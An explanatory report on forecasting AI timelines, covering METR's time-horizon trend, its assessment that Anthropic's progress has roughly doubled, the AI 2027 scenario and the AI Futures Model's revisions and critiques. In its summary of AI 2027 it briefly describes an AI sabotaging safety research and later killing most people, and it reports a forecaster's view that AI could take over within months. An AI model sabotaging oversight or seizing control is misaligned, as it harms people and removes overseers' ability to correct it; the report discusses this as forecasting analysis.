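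The dates in the table assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, AI would reach a horizon of one working year in mid-2028, after about 25 months instead of 37. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in the autumn of 2029. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, AI would not reach the working-year horizon until early 2031.

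An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would mean only that an AI meets the set success rate on tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project's forecasters argue that AI better than people at everything would have to have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such AI is coming, the horizon must first start growing faster than exponentially. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to expect that change at a horizon of five hours rather than five thousand.

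METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. The shorter doubling times since then could be the start of continuing acceleration or a one-time increase in the growth rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the change to companies rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, which had been small. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep multiplying. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when a doubling every 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year.

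The choice of scale could also create or hide a bend in a trend. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so the shape of a curve may reflect the measure more than the AI. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear case in METR's data, where tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in 2024 may have come from models crossing this easy stretch, but that can't explain the growth that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour, and getting from there to a working week by the autumn of 2026 took a doubling every three to four months.

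Those who expect the trend to speed up now rely mainly on evidence that AI is accelerating its own development, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. If the 80% horizon instead kept doubling every four months, it would by then be about 70 hours, or less than two weeks of a newcomer's work.

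## Evidence from inside AI companies

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the causes of past progress will remain equally strong. If AI has begun to do part of the research that improves AI, future progress will be faster than past rates suggest. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2050 because it looks 24 years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If progress is now 1.3 times as fast and stays that way, the date becomes 2045. At twice the old pace it becomes 2038, and at three times, 2034. If the pace is double now and doubles again every year, those 24 years of progress will take a little over three years.

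Most of this research happens inside a few companies, on models they have not released. Outsiders depend on what the companies publish, what their staff say, and what a few invited evaluators are allowed to report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding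 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for this assessment.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the company was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This judgement covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can check.

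Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. A single jump would be much weaker evidence that AI is contributing to its own improvement, but the unreleased models do not fit that account.

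When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case the 1.9 figure is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. That is consistent with Anthropic's account of the Mythos preview, quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". Human discoveries may therefore have started an acceleration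 that AI now sustains. METR's reasons for thinking that AI sustains it are not public.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The redactions also cover the analysis behind METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can check the index scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration and how it is likely to develop. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

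An earlier disclosure shows why outside access is useful. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

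Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed.

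### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains why in three steps.

First, AI improves through larger training runs as well as better software. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training runs keep growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows only as before, labour must speed up ninefold (three squared). Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that labour must speed up tenfold.

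The same arithmetic gives very different answers across METR's range. The table leaves out the third step and assumes that AI causes all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

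Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times faster, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The agreement only weakly supports it, because any reported speedup between about three and 25 times would have fallen within METR's range.

Self-reported gains in speed can also overstate gains in value, because people with AI take on extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. METR (2026) therefore separated the two in a survey of people who use AI at work. A researcher might, for example, use AI to finish in one week what would once have taken four. If two of those four weeks consisted of charts and checks worth only a quarter as much as her usual work, she could truthfully report a fourfold gain in speed, but she would have produced only two and a half weeks of value.

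Output figures should also be interpreted carefully. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output in the second quarter of 2026. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated the effect on research, assuming researchers had previously spent half their time coding. A standard economic formula gives a gain of the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and it could fall further if AI writes wordier programs or ones that hardly anyone needs. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader replied that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

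Company surveys can err in the other direction too. Anthropic used one in February 2026 to support its argument that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that it is better to ask employees who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means, even if they are not a representative sample.

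### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released on 18 November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

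If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, success rates of 23% and 46% on a three-hour task correspond roughly to 50% time horizons of 45 minutes and two and a half hours. The horizon would then have doubled every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend, but from a much lower starting point. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly after June, which would suggest that most of the gain came in the spring.

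The comparison is reliable only if staff gave the agents similar work in both months. As agents improve, staff may trust them with harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Staff may also learn which tasks to avoid giving them, which would exaggerate it. Outsiders can see the percentages, but only OpenAI can see the tasks and results behind them.

OpenAI's spending also suggests that the agents are useful. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. But the company's own costs are lower than list prices, and it has reasons to experiment with research agents before they pay for themselves.

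### What the companies and their staff expect

In September 2026, two months before it published the task figures, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated AI research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a target, and OpenAI attached no probability to it. "Intern" seems a fairly modest standard, since the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks a month later.

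In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a "likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He defined this as the point where "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". He said that, if pressed for a probability for 2027, he would give 30%.

Although Clark is an insider, he based his forecast mainly on public information. In one test he cites, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. On a harder test, in which AI systems refine small language models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions refined by human experts.

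Clark's main doubt was about creativity. He thought AI could already do much of the engineering, but had not yet shown the unusual insights that research sometimes needs. One team had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered interesting. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems, which weakens this reason for expecting 2028 rather than 2027. Clark had warned, though, that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

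Clark also wrote that if automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, this will reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", which people will have to fix with new inventions. His forecast therefore resembles that of Ben, the invented forecaster who expected AGI either soon or possibly much later. If 2028 ends without automated research, Clark's forecast should become later by much more than a year or two.

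In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly about how fast it would improve. Staff may have good reasons for their optimism, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to work at AI companies.

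### How forecasters reacted in November 2026

METR's assessment led several prominent forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Christiano was describing a possibility, not giving a median forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier.

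Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating from Anthropic's internal figures on how much of its research Claude was doing. He projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Some of these people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks the odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 are slightly less than even, and worries that others are treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

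Most of the new forecasts respond to the same assessment, so they should not count as several independent pieces of evidence. Opinion had also recently moved the other way. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, as saying that many people had moved their dates later over the past year, as "they realise how jagged AI performance is".

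### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Sceptics can accept METR's measurements and still doubt that AI caused the change. Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A human invention like this can speed up progress for a while and then stop producing gains. Reasoning models don't explain the 2026 change well, because they appeared in 2024, early in METR's baseline period. But the Mythos preview may have depended on a newer discovery of the same kind.

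Revenue growth is another possible cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) notes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. More revenue pays for more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but revenue also pays for more experiments and staff. METR probably considered this, since it looked at data on staffing and computing power, but outsiders cannot see how it separated these effects from those of AI.

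Todd's figures also show how an industry's growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Total revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from the faster-growing company becoming a larger part of the total. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it follows only Anthropic, but Anthropic may merely have been catching up. The lower figure for all developers gives that explanation some support.

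Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique of the thinking behind *AI 2027*, attributes progress in 2025 mostly to fierce competition between companies. Competition could explain the change since October 2025 only if it became much fiercer at about that time, which is possible but hard to measure.

As with time horizons, faster progress on the "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified" tasks that Understanding AI finds in most benchmarks may not carry over to other work. OpenAI's uneven results suggest that this is a problem even within AI research. If agents monitor training runs well but cannot reliably write the code that a project needs next, the project's pace still depends on people.

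Finally, the speed-up could be a one-off jump, which growth theory allows. METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### How much weight the evidence deserves

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate their progress and to play it down, so it would be too simple to dismiss all their evidence as advertising. Rapid progress impresses investors and customers, but it also invites regulation and can trigger a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's public statement in August was more reassuring than its private one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, on the same weekend that the company described how AI was accelerating its research.

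Selective publication is harder to correct for. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". A company can publish a striking chart and withhold a later, disappointing one. METR's assessment deserves more weight than company announcements because Anthropic did not pay the evaluators, and they chose what to examine within the access they had. METR's estimate of the rate of progress deserves considerable weight because it rests partly on published scores. The 80% credited to AI deserves less because METR calls it a guess and the supporting evidence is secret.

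A long-run forecaster should therefore move the date earlier, but not by halving the time remaining. In the example at the start, AGI arrives in 2038 instead of 2050 only if every ability it requires is now improving twice as fast. If one essential ability still needs 24 years at its old pace, the date stays at 2050 until AI also gets better at the research that would improve that ability. Anthropic's results over the next year should help show whether the acceleration comes more from AI or from a few human discoveries. If AI is driving it, progress should keep getting faster even if computing power and staff grow no faster than before. If human discoveries caused it, progress should slow again once Anthropic has used up the gains from them.

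## Scenarios and simulation models

If AI is speeding up its own development, extending a trend at a constant pace gives dates that are too late. To work out how this effect builds up as AI takes over more of the research, forecasters can write a scenario or build a simulation. A scenario describes a single possible future in detail, often month by month. A simulation is a set of equations that a computer runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Forecasters use the share of runs in which an event has happened by a given date as the probability that it will happen by then.

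The AI Futures Project published the best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 and the best-known recent simulation, the AI Futures Model, that December. It has since revised its forecasts three times and explained each revision, so outsiders can see how strongly the dates depend on the inputs.

### AI 2027

In the scenario, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 as it would if people worked without AI. A year later, the leading American company, called OpenBrain, has almost automated its coding, and China steals its model. AI then takes over the research and improves itself into a superintelligence within about a year. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

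The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills almost all of them with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up with one that shares the company's goals. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team added the second ending partly so that readers would not overestimate how certain the team was of disaster. The team also tried to write a good ending in which the safety problems took much longer to solve, but could not make the politics realistic.

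The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the date. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

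The most likely year for an event can come well before the median year. Suppose someone gives an event a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances through 2030 add up to only 48%, so the median falls in 2031.

A scenario in which each stage takes a typical amount of time also tends to finish too early. In an AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. Adding 15 months to 2032 gives 2033, two years before his median for TED-AI. The difference comes from futures in which one stage or the other takes very long, which a simulation includes but a scenario has to leave out.

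Rare events cause a similar problem. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises.

The team built a forecasting model to accompany *AI 2027*, but did not take the scenario's dates from it. Moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it, so they mostly used the model to explain their reasoning. The scenario is better evidence of how they think the stages connect than of when they expect them.

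### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project replaced that first model in December 2025. The new one starts with a company's researchers and its computing power for training and experiments. Both are growing very fast now, but the project assumes they will grow more slowly in the 2030s, because neither investment nor hiring can keep growing at the present rate. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress would slow, which is one reason the forecasts have such long tails.

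The model combines training computation and software efficiency into one quantity, called effective compute. If a company trains with four times as much computation and its software needs a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Effective compute then determines the AI's time horizon. METR plots horizons against release dates, but the model uses effective compute instead, so slower investment delays the trend and automated research brings it forward. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which coding counts as fully automated, which fixes how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Kokotajlo first chose three working years at 80% success.

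AI speeds up research before it reaches that point. The model adds AI's coding labour to that of the human engineers, and the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. More coding labour allows more experiments, as far as computing power permits, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each. The resulting software improvements raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. As in the growth equations, new ideas become harder to find, so the loop can speed up or fade.

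Once AI does all the coding, the simulation's results depend mostly on research taste. One input sets how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Another sets how much more a top researcher learns than a median one from the same experiments, which Lifland now puts at about four times. A run reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when AI's taste matches that of the best human researchers. Further gains in ability lead to TED-AI and then to superintelligence.

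If automating coding takes less effective compute than expected, the later stages of AI development probably will too. In simulation runs where coding is automated early, superintelligence therefore tends to follow quickly.

### Which inputs are judgement

Forecasters can estimate computing power, staff numbers and past time horizons from data, but they have to judge the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, the rate at which AI's taste improves, and how far research skill is from skill at everything else. The most influential judgement is how sharply the time-horizon trend bends upwards. If growth in effective compute is measured in factors of ten, and each doubling of the horizon needs 1% less growth than the last, ten doublings need 4% less in total than they would at a constant rate. A 10% reduction per doubling lowers the total by 35%.

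Lifland set this input by asking himself how much harder it is to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks than from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. He thinks an AI that can do 100-year tasks already has nearly every skill it needs for 500-year tasks. He wrote down his answers without looking at the dates they implied, then chose the curve that best matched them, giving a little weight to how well it fitted past data. In the 2025 model he gave 45% weight each to an exponential trend and a faster one, but he now gives the faster one 90%.

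The authors also adjust the results by hand. With Lifland's inputs, the December model's median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was five years, but his own forecast was two. His main stated reason for such adjustments is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it to 60%. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean that a published date reflects judgement about the model as well as about its inputs.

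### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The table gives the year or season by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that coding would be fully automated. Their April 2025 forecasts used a slightly stricter definition of full automation than the later Automated Coder milestone.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
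| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Both expected SAR, a later stage, in 2027 | Both expected SAR, a later stage, in 2027 |

The December model gave dates three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote that he was eager for real data on this speed-up, which could be used to test the model directly.

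The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again, for four reasons. METR had released an improved version of its task set, and the group added results for three new models. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he required from three working years to one.

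A simple extrapolation shows how much Kokotajlo's last two changes matter. The record 80% horizon of April 2026 was 1.5 hours. It would take 66 months to reach three working years if it doubled every 5.5 months, but 42 months to reach one working year if it doubled every four months. Most of the 24-month difference comes from the doubling time, which METR's data can at least inform, and the rest comes from Kokotajlo's change of mind about what an Automated Coder needs. The 42 months would end in autumn 2029, more than a year after his median. Most of that gap presumably comes from his assumption that progress will accelerate.

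By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to think the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting dates, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two methods, one based on company revenue and one, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. The preferred method assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

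Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the speed-up for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of his inputs changes the date.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AI now makes programmers 4 times as fast | September 2027 |
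| AI now makes programmers 1.04 times as fast | Spring 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thinks understated the effect. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model. The speed-up of 32 is the full model's median. The date now depends much less on the required level than it did with time horizons, which is an improvement. But it still varies by more than two and a half years depending on the present speed-up, which should be measurable.

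Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. The methods are not independent, though, because he based his inputs for all three on the same general picture of AI progress. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have biased their choices, and that Lifland saw the simple version's results before setting his inputs for this method.

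The August update also made the forecasts' assumptions about slowdowns consistent. Some of the authors had been assuming that nobody would slow AI down, while the model's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. All the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so earlier editions are not perfectly comparable with later ones.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

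METR's November assessment of Anthropic provided the kind of data Kokotajlo had wanted. Lifland and colleagues use the twofold acceleration and the 80% share credited to AI to calculate that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up.

The figure is consistent with treating the causes as factors that multiply. For a twofold acceleration, AI's 80% share then gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes give 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If AI instead accounted for 80% of the added speed, its contribution would be 1.8, so the method of conversion makes little difference. METR's uncertainty about the total matters much more, since its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4 at the same 80% share. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4.

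The August forecast that gave this less than a 4% chance used Kokotajlo's settings, the boldest of the three authors'. The speed-up also came five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. The December model had predicted later dates because its authors thought they had overestimated early speed-ups, but on METR's figures that correction went the wrong way. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter Second Thoughts had pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. That was a fair criticism at the time. Some of the reversal may reflect real change during the year, and some probably reflects poor measurement of the speed-up before METR's visit.

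The group then estimated when SAR would arrive, using several simple extrapolations and the full model. It kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index brings an ever larger gain in research speed | July or December 2027 |
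| Anthropic's tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up progress further and because the surviving runs usually start with better research taste, typically matching a median researcher's by September 2026. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, to match what they thought had happened by then, the dates became later.

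The filtered date deserves less weight than the simpler ones. In 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would pass the filter, and those would have unusual combinations of inputs. They match one observation, but the authors could not establish why the model had originally missed it. If the model has the wrong structure, filtering selects the inputs that best mask the error. The simple extrapolations rely on fewer assumptions, and most of them still give dates in the second half of 2027.

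All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for SAR had been around the end of 2028.

### Criticisms and replies

The forum writer titotal, whose criticism later led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct a survey result, criticized the first model in 2025. One objection was that its accelerating curve makes the horizon infinite after a fixed time, no matter how weak the AI is at the start. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an AI that begins with a one-hour horizon reaches a horizon of one working year in 27 months. An AI that begins with a one-second horizon needs only nine months more, whereas at a constant pace it would need almost four years more. The forecast date therefore depends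 mostly on the choice of curve and very little on the AI's present ability.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points, which led the team to change the model. He credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with noticing some of the problems first. He rejects titotal's broader argument that models like this have little value, because people will form views about AI's future anyway and a written model lets others find the mistakes, as titotal did. That is a good reason to publish the model, but not to treat its dates as measurements. The team has answered part of the objection, since the current model's runs cover many degrees of acceleration and the method based on programmers' speed depends less on the curve's shape.

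Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he argues that AI may have contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR concluded. METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments as an important cause, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run. Tadepalli estimates that doubling the growth of this computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, leaving at most a 1.6-fold speed-up for AI, not far below 1.7. He expects the effect of computing power to be larger, and about as important as AI's, in which case each would account for a factor of about 1.4.

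Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure is probably too low for Anthropic, because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed and comes from a different company, and Tadepalli agrees that the true effect is larger. Still, his question seems better than asking for a multiple, because people have to think about what they would give up.

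Lifland and colleagues concede that the self-reports may be too high. Their extrapolation of research taste does not need a precise split between AI and other causes, because it assumes only that the recent pace is real and will continue. The filtered model also depends on the split, and the evidence for that split remains secret. A forecast for all of AI research therefore rests partly on a guess that the forecasters cannot check.

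Mowshowitz and Tadepalli object to how forecasters reacted to METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are closer to the truth, but asks why so many people needed METR to confirm what the companies had been telling them for months. On this view, the November revision corrected an earlier failure to pay attention. The AI Futures Project has always told readers to expect changes in both directions, and a forecaster who never revised a forecast would be worse. But Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from 2027 to late 2029 and back to about 2027 in nineteen months, so any edition quoted now will probably differ from the next by a year or more.

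Naam criticises the original scenario, *AI 2027*, for assuming far more autonomy than AI shows at work. The tasks it assumed AI could complete with 80% success were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest, and 114 times as long as Google's. The group later preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, which avoids some of this problem because AI can make people faster even if it cannot finish long tasks alone. The problem remains for SAR, which has to work without people.

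### The step from research to everything else

The forecast for TED-AI is weaker than the one for SAR. If "probably" means a 75% chance of SAR in 2027, then a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 requires two thirds of the futures that reach SAR in 2027 to reach TED-AI by the end of that year. Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress in AI research, which provides no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will automate its own research, but think that a lack of data from other kinds of work will then hold it back.

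Davidson (2026) takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report*. He says that the new evidence strongly supports earlier automation of AI research and moderately supports an intelligence explosion afterwards, though he calls an explosion "far from inevitable". If extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, scarce computing power cannot be as strict a limit as some economists believed. It could still become a strict limit later, and some new methods may work only at a scale that companies have not yet reached.

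### Estimating the effect of a slowdown

The model is also used to compare futures with and without a particular policy. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that the simulation model probably understates the delay slightly. Anthropic's research continues during those six weeks, so most of what the company learns will still be available when training begins.

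Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves AI. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed as a legal requirement, would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. A repeated wait causes more delay than a single pause because it slows each round of the feedback loop.

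In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same simulation model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result confirms what the simulation model implies, but it is not independent evidence that the simulation model is right.

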